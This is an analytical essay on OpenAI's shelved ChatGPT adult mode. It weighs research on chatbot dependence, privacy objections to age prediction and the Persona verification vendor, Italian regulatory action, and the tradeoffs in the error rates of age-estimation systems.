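Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, and her team wrote the rules for how people may use the company's products. She told colleagues that she opposed adult mode, according to Futurism, which again drew on the Journal. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax...'*, she warned that OpenAI's defenses against child exploitation content were too weak, and that keeping teenagers out would be much harder than executives seemed to think. These reported warnings are about children rather than dependence among adults.

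OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to the part of the Journal's article that The Currency republished. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she said in a statement also quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at the company.

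The public record does not settle this dispute. The timing made some commentators suspicious, but timing alone cannot show why a company fired someone.

### What the trials found about dependence

OpenAI had helped to run one of the largest experiments on emotional dependence almost a year before the council met. With the MIT Media Lab, it recruited 2,539 adults, and 981 completed the study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use of the chatbot and emotional dependence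 on it, which means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed when separated from it.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialized less. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it, more likely to use it compulsively and less social with other people. Most participants were far from dependent, though, and the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

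The link with heavy use is the result most often used against chatbots, but the trial can't show whether heavy use caused dependence. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants chose how long to chat beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made people dependent, or people prone to dependence may have used ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the average changes could reflect the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Three employees said in an article on the MIT Media Lab's website that some people inside OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The safety researchers' idea of nudging people to take breaks during very long sessions then stalled for months.

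Two of the randomized comparisons are relevant to adult mode. For the same amount of time spent, people who used text became more dependent than people who used either voice, and adult mode would have been text only. But people assigned personal topics became less dependent than people who chose their own, although they were slightly lonelier. This is only weak evidence against the idea that intimate conversation makes people dependent, because the personal prompts were things like reflecting on what one is grateful for, which is very different from sexual chat.

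A four-week trial comes closer to testing whether a chatbot's manner can create attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to have short conversations with one version every weekday. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised "separation distress" (sadness when conversations ended) by about 6 percentage points and the feeling of being understood by about 10.

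Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, and 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet separation distress kept growing. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern familiar from addiction research, and they found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after the four weeks. Because the study assigned versions at random, it is good evidence that warmth itself causes some attachment. It doesn't show that the attachment was harmful, and attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, not the warmest.

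Kirk and colleagues also assigned conversation topics at random. Participants who discussed emotional matters came to rely on the model almost 9 points more than those who discussed British politics. The OpenAI trial found the opposite for personal topics, but it compared them with conversations where participants chose the subject, and it used a different measure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

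Neither trial included sexual conversation. The British trial's warm model is the closest thing to a flirtatious chatbot that anyone has tested on this scale, but the researchers built it to be friendly.

### How many users are affected

On October 27, 2025, two weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI published an estimate of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI is concerned about people whose attachment to the model comes at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

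OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change a lot. It also says an update cut unwanted responses in this area by about 80%. That update is presumably part of what Altman meant by new tools. The clinicians who graded the model's answers on mental health topics, including reliance, agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what a good response is.

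These figures do not single out sexual chat. They describe ChatGPT without adult mode, so they can serve only as a baseline.

Emotional use of ChatGPT is also uneven. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report to the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed a given cue rarely or never. In the top tenth the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. The cues included loneliness, affection and pet names, but the report does not cover erotica. If sexual chat causes dependence, the harm would probably also fall on a small group, and a study of average users could easily miss it.

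### The 2026 studies of companion chatbots

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. They surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 at the end. Users who kept up intense use, companionship or self-disclosure had lower well-being at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their well-being at the start.

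Displacement, one of the risks on the OpenAI employees' list, was the explanation that best fitted the data. People who used the chatbots more intensely spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others were less happy. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each additional standard deviation of contact went with about 0.15 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations through displacement. The study is observational, so a third factor such as a breakup or an illness could have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation.

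Only about 12 of the 331 people still using chatbots at the end of the study by Zhang and colleagues described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner. The findings therefore concern companionship and provide very little evidence about sexual chat.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) tested whether AI use causes loneliness by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, and the difference was still there two weeks after people had gone back to AI. Yet 84% of the participants mostly used AI for productivity. The result supports the fear that chatbots crowd out human contact, but it suggests that they can do so even when people use them mainly for work, in which case erotica would not be the special danger that the Expert Council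 took it to be.

Some research is more favorable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review paper, cites a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. It also cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better than texting with a companion. Both results can be true, because a stranger provides less companionship than someone you text every day.

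### What is known about sexual chat itself

When OpenAI was planning adult mode, there was almost no research on sexual chat with AI. In January 2025, Pearson and Curtis wrote in *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* that AI sexting was "yet to be formally studied". They thought it might help people understand their own sexuality better and be more honest with partners, or it might satisfy them enough that they lost interest in partners.

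The most direct evidence since then on compulsive use comes from Reddit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 posts and comments in which people discussed being hooked on chatbots, 23 of which concerned compulsive sexual use. One person left Character.AI because its filter was frustrating, moved to an unfiltered service and described developing a "masturbation addiction". Another was already using ChatGPT for sexual stories and spent a lot of time learning how to get past its restrictions. Several valued getting exactly what they wanted, including scenes too unusual to find anywhere else.

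These accounts make compulsive use believable, but they can't show how common it is, because the researchers sought out people who felt addicted. They are even weaker evidence of escalation. Finding a niche scene that one always wanted is different from developing a taste for more extreme ones, and the researchers didn't measure tastes over time. Shen and colleagues did not treat sexual use as a separate type of addiction. There is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots of any kind, as the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes.

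When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. Another review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, compares these reactions to withdrawal. But people also grieve when they lose something that was good for them, so the reaction alone can't show whether the roleplay had been good for these users. Users protested in a similar way when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in 2025, and some said they had lost a romantic relationship, according to *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025). ChatGPT had no adult mode then, so people can evidently become romantically attached to a chatbot without one.

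Researchers have studied romantic attachment to chatbots more closely than sexual chat, but on a tiny scale. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) draws on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. The researchers concluded that features of the chatbots worked together to "manufacture intimacy". A sample this small can show how such a relationship feels and what the software does to prolong it, but not how often it goes wrong.

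Even the amount of sexual chat is uncertain. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual roleplay was the main subject of fewer than 8% of Reddit posts about relationships with AI companions. But the study assigned each post only one topic, and people may not want to discuss their sex lives with strangers. By contrast, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of popular chatbots on Character.AI, found that most were explicitly intimate or hinted that they could be, and only 5% had descriptions of clearly non-intimate relationships.

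None of the randomized trials measured sexual chat, and the studies that did look at it have no comparison group. The case that erotica deepens dependence is therefore an inference: warmth increases attachment, sex usually involves warmth, and a small group of users already becomes very attached. I would call this inference reasonable but unproven, except that it is weakened by the possibility that people may use erotica briefly and for its own sake, as many use pornography, without forming a bond.

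### The reply that adults may take the risk

Defenders of adult mode can argue, without proving it harmless, that adults may take risks with their own feelings and that most would come to no harm. Altman noted in October that many users have no mental health problems, and by OpenAI's own figures, only 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. TechRadar, though wary of the plan, asked why a steamy story from a chatbot should be treated differently from a romance novel in a bookshop.

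This reply seems right to me for someone who wants an explicit story now and then. OpenAI would need a better reason to refuse them than that somebody else might become dependent.

The argument from freedom is less convincing for the people the council had in mind. It assumes that users are doing what they want to do, but some of the people in Shen and colleagues' study were trying to stop and could not. OpenAI would also influence their choice, since it designs the chatbot and decides how warm it is. Altman accepted part of this point when he said that users in a mental health crisis would get different treatment. But dependence can build up for months without a crisis, so a system that looks for crises may detect it late.

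The 0.15% figure may not apply to adult mode either. It covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only want help with a cover letter, whereas adult mode would cover only people who chose to turn on sexual content. If 30 million people used it, OpenAI's general rate would mean that 45,000 of them showed heightened attachment in a given week. A rate 20 times higher would mean 900,000. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth, and the strength of the reply depends largely on that.

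### The study that would decide it

When OpenAI shelved the mode, it said it wanted long-term research on these questions. The most useful study would be a randomized trial of adult mode itself, with verified adults who have asked for it and agreed to take part. One group would get adult mode at once, a second would get a version of ChatGPT that can be romantic but not explicit, and a third would use ordinary ChatGPT while waiting for adult mode. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of adding sexual content to romantic chat, which no existing study can do.

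The trial should last at least six months, because compulsive use and changes in relationships take time to appear. Researchers could reuse the four questionnaires from the OpenAI and MIT trial and add questions about partners, sex and time spent with others in person. Automated classifiers could test for escalation by recording how extreme each person's requests were each month, without any human reading them. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* showed that sexual roleplay can be recorded as it happens, using keystroke data, though its subjects were young people. At the end, half of the first group could give up the mode for two weeks, as in Kraut and Yang's experiment, to see whether they felt better or worse without it.

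The main difficulty would be recruiting enough people. At a rate of 0.15%, a trial with 981 people would contain one or two cases of heightened attachment. To detect a doubling of that rate with the usual 80% power and 5% significance, researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group. Few universities could run a trial that large, but OpenAI could, by releasing the mode in stages to people who consent. Because the company stands to earn money from a favorable result, outside researchers should run the analysis and publish their plan in advance.

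They should also compare the most dependent tenth of each group, as well as the averages. If those people were no worse off with adult mode than without it, the Expert Council's main objection would be much weaker. If they were clearly worse off, OpenAI would have to decide how much harm to a minority it could accept for the sake of everyone else's freedom, and better age prediction would not make that decision easier.

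## The case against guessing users' ages

Some critics object to the age gate itself, and would do so even if OpenAI had never considered erotica and only wanted to keep teenagers away from violent stories. OpenAI has shelved adult mode but still estimates users' ages, so the objection remains.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit that defends privacy and free speech online, argues in *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2026) that every form of age assurance, including estimation, hurts privacy and increases the risk of identity theft. Much of EFF's campaign is aimed at laws on age assurance. Its *AI and Age Gating* describes generative AI as a popular target for such laws and warns that people could lose the ability to look things up without having their identity tracked from site to site.

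EFF also opposes age gates that companies introduce by choice. In February 2026 the chat platform Discord planned to restrict users it estimated to be under 18, or had too little information about, until they proved their age. This is close to what OpenAI does. In *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), EFF complained that age gates were "landing in platforms and jurisdictions where they're not required".

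### What adults give up

OpenAI has to assess adults too in order to find the teenagers among its users. Its model considers the general topics people discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. Altman has compared conversations with ChatGPT to those with a doctor or a lawyer. Someone who asks about a diagnosis at 3 a.m. probably doesn't expect the question to be used to estimate their age.

Guessing users' ages from their conversations is a new use of that data. OpenAI could answer that it already processes the conversations to reply to them, and that a guess about whether someone is over 18 reveals little more. That is a fair point if the model only receives labels such as "algebra homework", but OpenAI hasn't said whether it does. Adults may also start avoiding subjects they think will make them look young, although nobody seems to have measured this.

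Adults mistaken for minors can lose features without breaking any rule. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* contrasts a new account that discusses homework and video games in the evening with a three-year-old account that asks tax questions at ten in the morning. A 35-year-old teacher who opens an account and plans lessons after dinner could easily resemble the first account.

Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors have to give a photo of their face or an identity document to Persona, a company they may never have heard of, to correct the error. OpenAI doesn't describe any way for them to learn which signals led to the prediction. Shops also ask young-looking customers for ID, and most people accept it, but those customers can guess why they were asked, and the cashier just glances at the card and hands it back.

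An adult wrongly given the teen version of ChatGPT may never notice if they only want help with spreadsheets, but a novelist writing a violent scene probably will. Verifying one's age currently suggests very little about a person. If adult mode had required it for access to erotica, having verified would have hinted at a person's sexual interests.

Outside Italy, OpenAI asks for proof of age only from adults who want to undo an estimate, so most adults never have to show a face or a document. This makes ChatGPT a poor fit for EFF's objection that age verification applies to all users because a site can't find the minors without checking everyone. Age prediction is less intrusive than a universal ID check in this respect, but it examines the habits of far more people than will ever have to prove their age.

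### Adults in the teen version

Some adults ended up in the restricted version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, written around the rollout of January 20, 2026, reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had been affected. TechRadar said the problem had persisted since OpenAI began testing the feature a couple of months earlier.

The TechRadar article quotes Reddit users, who were mostly angry about the remedy. One called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies". Another threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie, which suggests it hadn't yet. A third understood OpenAI's reasons but wanted a less invasive method. Some users suspected that OpenAI was preparing to identify everyone, or might train models on what they submitted. The article presents no evidence for either suspicion and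 notes that OpenAI denied the second.

TechRadar documented these cases thinly, without giving any misjudged adult's age, when they lost access, or how long it took them to get it back. It suggested that new accounts and late-night use might trigger the restrictions, but the writer was interpreting OpenAI's signals, not reporting a finding about particular people.

The complaints show that the model mistakes some adults for teens, but not how often. With 800 million weekly users, even a very rare error would produce many angry posts, and people the model classifies correctly have no reason to write one. Many misjudged adults may also never complain. Notebookcheck wrote in August that adults notice they are in the teen version when content is missing, so those who don't ask for such content may not realize they are in it.

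OpenAI admits that the model makes mistakes, but has not published how many adults the model has mistaken for minors or how many have appealed. An appeal rate would be an incomplete measure of these mistakes, since it would leave out adults who didn't notice, couldn't verify their age or refused to.

### The dispute over Persona

Persona sells identity checks to many companies, and age checks are among the simpler ones. On February 16, 2026, less than a month after the age prediction rollout, a security researcher known as Celeste and two colleagues published an analysis of Persona's code. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* reports that they had found 2,456 files on an openly accessible server.

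The files described 269 different checks. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they included facial recognition against watchlists and searches for "adverse media", or news linking a person to, for example, terrorism or espionage. One server, Onyx, had the same name as a surveillance product used by the US immigration agency ICE. Persona had also taken money from Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, who cofounded the data analysis company Palantir. People online combined these facts into a theory that ChatGPT users' selfies were going to the government.

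The evidence doesn't support that theory. The researchers themselves found no reference to ICE in the code. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, denied any relationship with ICE or Palantir and said an employee had named the server after a Pokémon. He also told Gioino that the 269 checks are options and a company verifying ages wouldn't need all of them.

The exposed files contained front-end code, not personal data. Front-end code runs in a visitor's browser, and these files were easier for people to read than the version browsers normally download. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote that the server was a test system with no customer data, and that Persona shut it down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the findings. He admitted that the company's policy on such files had been unclear and that Persona had paid too little attention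 to how the exposure would look. The code can show what Persona's software is able to do, but not which checks it ran on ChatGPT users.

Public records of web certificates show that Persona had run a service at an address containing "openai-watchlistdb" since November 2023. Celeste (2026), in *the watchers, pt. 2*, published ten emails exchanged with Song, who said the service compares names, birthdates and countries with public sanctions lists, stores nothing, and contains no code for processing faces. He also said that Persona sends no data it processes for OpenAI to the American or Canadian agencies that collect reports of financial crime.

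Song knew that Celeste would publish his answers, and he supplied a signed statement, so he had a lot to lose by lying. But Celeste could not check his answers from outside, and neither can users.

The service began more than two years before the age prediction rollout, so Persona can't have built it for these appeals. It's unclear whether adults who appeal an age estimate also go through it, because OpenAI's help page on age prediction doesn't mention sanctions lists and Song did not say which users the service screens. This matters because, by Song's figures, more than 99% of matches on sanctions lists and lists of political figures are false, and he didn't explain what OpenAI does after a match.

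Song answered six of eighteen questions in full and three in part, by Celeste's count. The questions still open include whether police can obtain the data of people who fail a screening, and how often Persona's software wrongly flags a real selfie as fake. OpenAI did not respond when The Blaze asked about the findings.

OpenAI promises to delete the data within seven days, but Song described the process a little differently. He told Celeste that OpenAI's general limit is one year, but that Persona schedules age-check data for deletion as soon as the check is finished. These statements can both be true if seven days is the outer limit for age checks and one year is the limit for other kinds of verification.

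Fast deletion reduces the risk, because a thief could steal at most about a week of uploads. But in 2025 hackers gained access to government IDs that more than 70,000 people had submitted to meet Discord's age requirements, Gioino reported. That breach was at 5CA, a customer support contractor, and did not involve Persona.

A less intrusive check may be possible. Discord tested Persona for less than a month, dropped it, and then required any partner estimating age from faces to do so entirely on the user's device. Discord said that Persona "did not meet that bar", as EFF (2026) noted in an update on February 25. Song has said that Persona offers on-device checks, but OpenAI doesn't appear to use them. It tells users that Persona will delete their selfies, which wouldn't be necessary if the selfies never left their devices.

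OpenAI could be plainer about what it is asking users to provide. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* criticized the January announcement for calling the check fast and simple without using words such as "biometrics" or "facial recognition". The help page now describes the selfie and the ID clearly, but it still doesn't use either term.

### What privacy regulators have done

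Unlike these critics, the privacy regulator that has pursued OpenAI hardest over age wanted more checking. On March 30, 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. One reason, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), was that ChatGPT did not verify users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13. The Garante feared that children would get answers unsuited to their development.

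The Garante agreed in April 2023 to lift the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly for failing to set up age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

OpenAI won on jurisdiction. Under EU data protection law, a company with its main European office in one country deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that the Garante should have handed the case over then. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) describes the ruling as based almost entirely on this procedural point, so we can't tell from the ruling whether ChatGPT's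 age checks had been adequate.

This history is the most likely reason Italy has its own age-check procedure, though OpenAI mentions only unspecified legal requirements. The procedure was still in place in November 2026, eight months after the court annulled the fine, so it evidently doesn't depend on that decision. Adults in Italy who appeal an age estimate also face stricter checks, since Persona may ask them for both a selfie and an ID.

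The Irish authority now has the leading role but appears to have taken no public action on age prediction. In August, OpenAI was still telling users that the system would reach the EU "in the coming weeks", as it had since January. The unexplained delay may mean that European privacy rules are hard to satisfy.

### How far OpenAI's reply goes

OpenAI acknowledges that adults lose some privacy, but in September 2025 it called this "a worthy tradeoff", as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. It also says that adults who verify their age are exempt from further predictions, and that Persona does not give it their selfies or ID documents.

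The first answer depends on whether making teenagers safer justifies the privacy that adults give up. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge that without knowing how many teenagers the system identifies. The trade may well be worthwhile, since a few minutes spent verifying one's age with Persona is a small burden if it keeps a vulnerable 14-year-old away from dangerous material.

Adults can end the guessing by verifying their age, but they must supply much stronger evidence of who they are. Someone who dislikes both being profiled and showing ID has to accept one or the other. The assurance that OpenAI never sees the document helps people who distrust OpenAI, but not those who worry about Persona having it.

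None of these answers helps adults who cannot verify their age. Adults whom ChatGPT has treated as minors from the start may not have the option. Others have no valid photo ID. In some countries they may only need a selfie, but a 19-year-old with a young face could fail that check. OpenAI could fix part of this by offering verification to every account it places in the teen version and by accepting other evidence of age.

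Adults who choose not to verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with teen protections, email OpenAI to object to how it uses their data, or switch to another chatbot. OpenAI is right that it doesn't force them to hand anything over, but if they stay, they are under rules written for children. An on-device check might persuade some of them to verify. OpenAI has no remedy for those who object on principle to proving their age, which fits the priority it gave teen safety from the beginning.

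## How accurate the age estimate had to be

OpenAI has never published an error rate for its age prediction model or said how low the rate had to be before it would launch adult mode. Parents need that rate to judge how far they can rely on an age gate, and adults need it to judge how much inconvenience to accept from one.

Simo came closest to stating a requirement in December 2025, when she said OpenAI wanted to get better at age prediction before launching adult mode. The company was then testing whether its model could recognize teenagers without misjudging adults. But "better" isn't a level anyone can check, because even a slight improvement would qualify.

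OpenAI's written statements are no more specific. When it announced age prediction in September 2025, OpenAI warned that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age" and told families that parental controls would be the most reliable tool in the meantime. At the January rollout, it promised to keep improving accuracy and to track the results closely. Its help page says that age prediction "is not perfect". None of these documents gives an accuracy target, though the company may well have had an internal one.

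### The case for allowing no leaks

No target would have been low enough for some critics. When Altman promised erotica, Mark Cuban replied that no parent would "trust that their kids can’t get through your age gating". Roytburg (2025), in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*, also quotes him asking "Why take the risk?" and predicting that parents would push their children toward other chatbots.

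Cuban's warning doesn't depend on the model's error rate, because parents can't see whether it misses 12% of minors or 1%. They would act on hearing that a classmate got in. His warning is a prediction about parents' behavior, and nobody knows whether it was right because adult mode never launched.

He also insisted that pornography wasn't his main concern. "This is about kids developing ‘relationships’ with an LLM", he wrote, meaning a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. This makes it a weaker reply to say that teenagers can find explicit material elsewhere. But teenagers can already form relationships with ChatGPT, so his concern is only partly about adult mode.

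Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide, told the US Senate that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into explicit, sexualized conversations. Her lawsuit against the company concerns a different product with different safeguards, but it helps explain why people with such a case in mind aren't reassured to hear that only a small percentage of minors would be mistaken for adults.

According to The Decoder, the Expert Council thought minors would inevitably find ways into adult mode. A 15-year-old who wants access can borrow a parent's account or avoid mentioning school, so an error rate measured on teenagers who aren't trying to get in would understate the problem.

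In October 2025, Jenny Kim, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, asked how OpenAI would keep children out of the adult content mode. According to Fortune, the company answered inquiries about the plan by pointing to the age prediction system it was building. How well this would keep children out depended on how accurately the system estimated age.

Taken literally, the demand that no minors get through rules out adult mode, because no age gate stops every minor. Even a strict ID check can fail if a teenager borrows a document. The position is coherent, but OpenAI had already rejected it by making the launch depend on a model that would always make some mistakes. The company then had to decide how many minors mistaken for adults it could accept.

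### The two reported figures

Public knowledge of the model's accuracy comes from two newspaper reports in March 2026. According to Engadget, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that around 100 million users under 18 were on ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* also gives the 12% figure, but without the words "at one point". The Journal's wording means that the 12% dates from an unknown time, so the rate may have been higher or lower when OpenAI shelved the mode.

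Later that month the Financial Times reported an error rate of more than 10%. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) repeats this figure, as does Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, which applies it to the techniques OpenAI had introduced since the start of the year. Axios wrote that ChatGPT had failed to predict "users' ages" with an error rate above 10%. Engadget, Heise and Axios don't specify which users' ages the system got wrong.

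The Journal's 12% figure is a share of minors. Twelve percent of 100 million minors is 12 million people, or 1.5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The website AI Productivity misread the figure and concluded that "roughly one in ten users could be incorrectly aged", which would be 80 million people.

The simplest explanation is that both newspapers were describing the same kind of error, since 12% is more than 10%. Business Today (2026) also treated the Financial Times figure as a risk of underage access. The figure could instead be a share of all users, but nothing in the coverage shows that it is.

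A single error rate for all users wouldn't be very informative. A system that labeled all 800 million users as adults would misclassify all 100 million minors, but its error rate would be only 12.5%. A useful model could have the same overall rate.

There is some doubt about the 12% too. Teenagers who state their real age get the restricted version whatever the model estimates, so it matters whether the measurement included them. Suppose half of the 100 million minors are honest about their age:

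- If the 12% covers all minors, and the honest ones are never missed, then all 12 million missed minors come from the 50 million who claim to be adults. The model misses 24% of that group.
- If the 12% covers only minors who claim to be adults, the model misses 6 million people.

It is unclear from the reports which is right. They also give no rate for adults misjudged as minors, so there is no public figure for half of the requirement Simo described.

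In its reported replies, OpenAI didn't dispute the figures. It told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. It told the Financial Times that the error rate was within the industry's standard range and that the company was still working on accuracy.

### Trading one error for the other

OpenAI could have missed fewer minors at any time by lowering the threshold for classifying a user as a minor, but it would have misclassified more adults. The number of misclassified adults would have risen quickly because adults greatly outnumber minors on ChatGPT.

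The illustrative calculation below assumes 100 million minors and 700 million adults, and applies the Journal's 12% error rate to all the minors. The other three error rates are invented.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minors missed | 12% | 3% |
| Minors missed | 12 million | 3 million |
| Minors flagged | 88 million | 97 million |
| Share of adults misjudged | 5% | 20% |
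| Adults misjudged | 35 million | 140 million |
| Everyone flagged | 123 million | 237 million |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 28% | 59% |

With the higher threshold, the system classifies 95% of adults correctly, but more than a quarter of the people it places in the under-18 experience are adults, because there are seven adults for every minor. Each percentage point of error among adults affects 7 million people, compared with 1 million among minors.

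Moving to the lower threshold would catch 9 million more minors but misclassify 105 million more adults as minors, nearly twelve for each extra minor caught. Most people in the teen version would then be adults. The error rate across all 800 million users would triple, from about 6% to 18%, even though the system would be much better at protecting teenagers.

Reducing the share of missed minors further would mean misclassifying many more adults. If the scores of minors and adults each follow a bell curve of the same width, a model about as good as the one in the table would have to classify roughly a third of adults as minors to miss only 1% of minors. That is well over 200 million adults, and the model would still classify a million minors as adults.

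Whether it is worth misjudging twelve adults to catch one more minor depends on how much harm each mistake does. If misjudged adults can fix the error with a quick selfie, misjudging twelve of them may be justified to keep a 14-year-old away from sexual roleplay. The tradeoff looks worse if many of those adults can't verify their age, or if the missed teenager would only have seen a somewhat bloodier short story. The latter is closer to the current situation, since OpenAI has shelved adult mode.

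The threshold that suits ChatGPT today might not have suited ChatGPT with erotica. OpenAI could have set a second, much lower threshold for adult mode, so that an adult with a borderline score kept the ordinary adult version but had to prove their age for erotica. OpenAI hasn't said whether it considered this.

Only a better model can reduce both errors at once. With error rates of 3% for minors and 5% for adults, a model would miss 3 million minors and misjudge 35 million adults. To meet Simo's requirement, OpenAI had to reduce both errors, which it couldn't have done by moving the threshold.

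These numbers have probably grown, since OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share of minors has stayed the same, a 12% miss rate would now mean missing 15 million minors.

### Why 12 million is not a count of minors reaching erotica

At OpenAI's scale, a 12% error rate meant the system would have treated 12 million minors as adults in an ordinary week. Several other conditions would have had to be met before any of them had an explicit conversation, so Engadget's claim that the error rate "would have translated to millions of minors accessing erotic chats" doesn't follow.

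Business Today reported that adult mode "would likely require users to verify that they are over 18". If so, a teenager whom the system mistook for an adult would still have had to pass that check. The teenager would also have had to choose to turn the mode on, and many teenagers use ChatGPT for little besides homework.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the 12 million missed minors had tried to use adult mode. Without an age check, all 2.4 million of them would have got in. With a check that stopped nine in ten, 240,000 would have. Both numbers are large, though 240,000 is a fiftieth of 12 million.

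The missed minors are also probably older than the average minor using ChatGPT. A 17-year-old's habits are much closer to an adult's than a 13-year-old's are, so the model's mistakes should cluster just below 18. That makes the 12 million figure somewhat less alarming, though 17-year-olds are still minors and some of those missed would be younger.

Other factors push the estimate up. Teenagers who want sexual content have more reason to lie about their age, so they may be overrepresented among the minors the system misses. The 12 million figure also covers only one week. Over a year, new teenagers would sign up, and OpenAI writes that predictions can change over time, so more than 12 million minors could spend at least some time in the adult version. A teenager using a parent's account might not be counted as a minor at all.

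Engadget was right that ChatGPT's scale made the 12% error rate serious. But calculating how many minors would have read erotica also requires knowing how many would have tried and how well the next check would have worked.

### How accurate similar systems are

OpenAI has appealed to industry standards, and the most useful public source for comparison is a trial that the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, ran for the Australian government before Australia introduced a minimum age for social media. The trial covered age estimates based on both faces and behavior.

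Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports tests on more than 27,000 facial images under controlled conditions. Thirteen vendors took part. The best systems' age estimates were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. Persona, which handles OpenAI's appeals, was among the vendors using facial analysis.

An average error of about a year and a half is large for telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If a system's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 1.4 years, it would estimate that someone who has just turned 17 is 18 or older about 28% of the time. Requiring an estimated age of at least 21 would cut that to about 1%, but the system would then turn away about 72% of people who have just turned 20.

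The industry calls the gap between the legal age and the pass mark a buffer, which works much like OpenAI's threshold. The trial's report calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age limit without either a margin of error or a buffer. According to the report, a service that uses a buffer will inevitably reject some adults by mistake and needs another method to correct those mistakes.

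Most systems in the trial reached a true positive rate of at least 92% for people aged 18 or over, with a pass mark of 19. In the usual sense of the term, a true positive here is an adult whom the system accepts as an adult, so these systems would have turned away up to 8% of adults. The rate would not measure how many minors got through, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 12%, which covers only minors.

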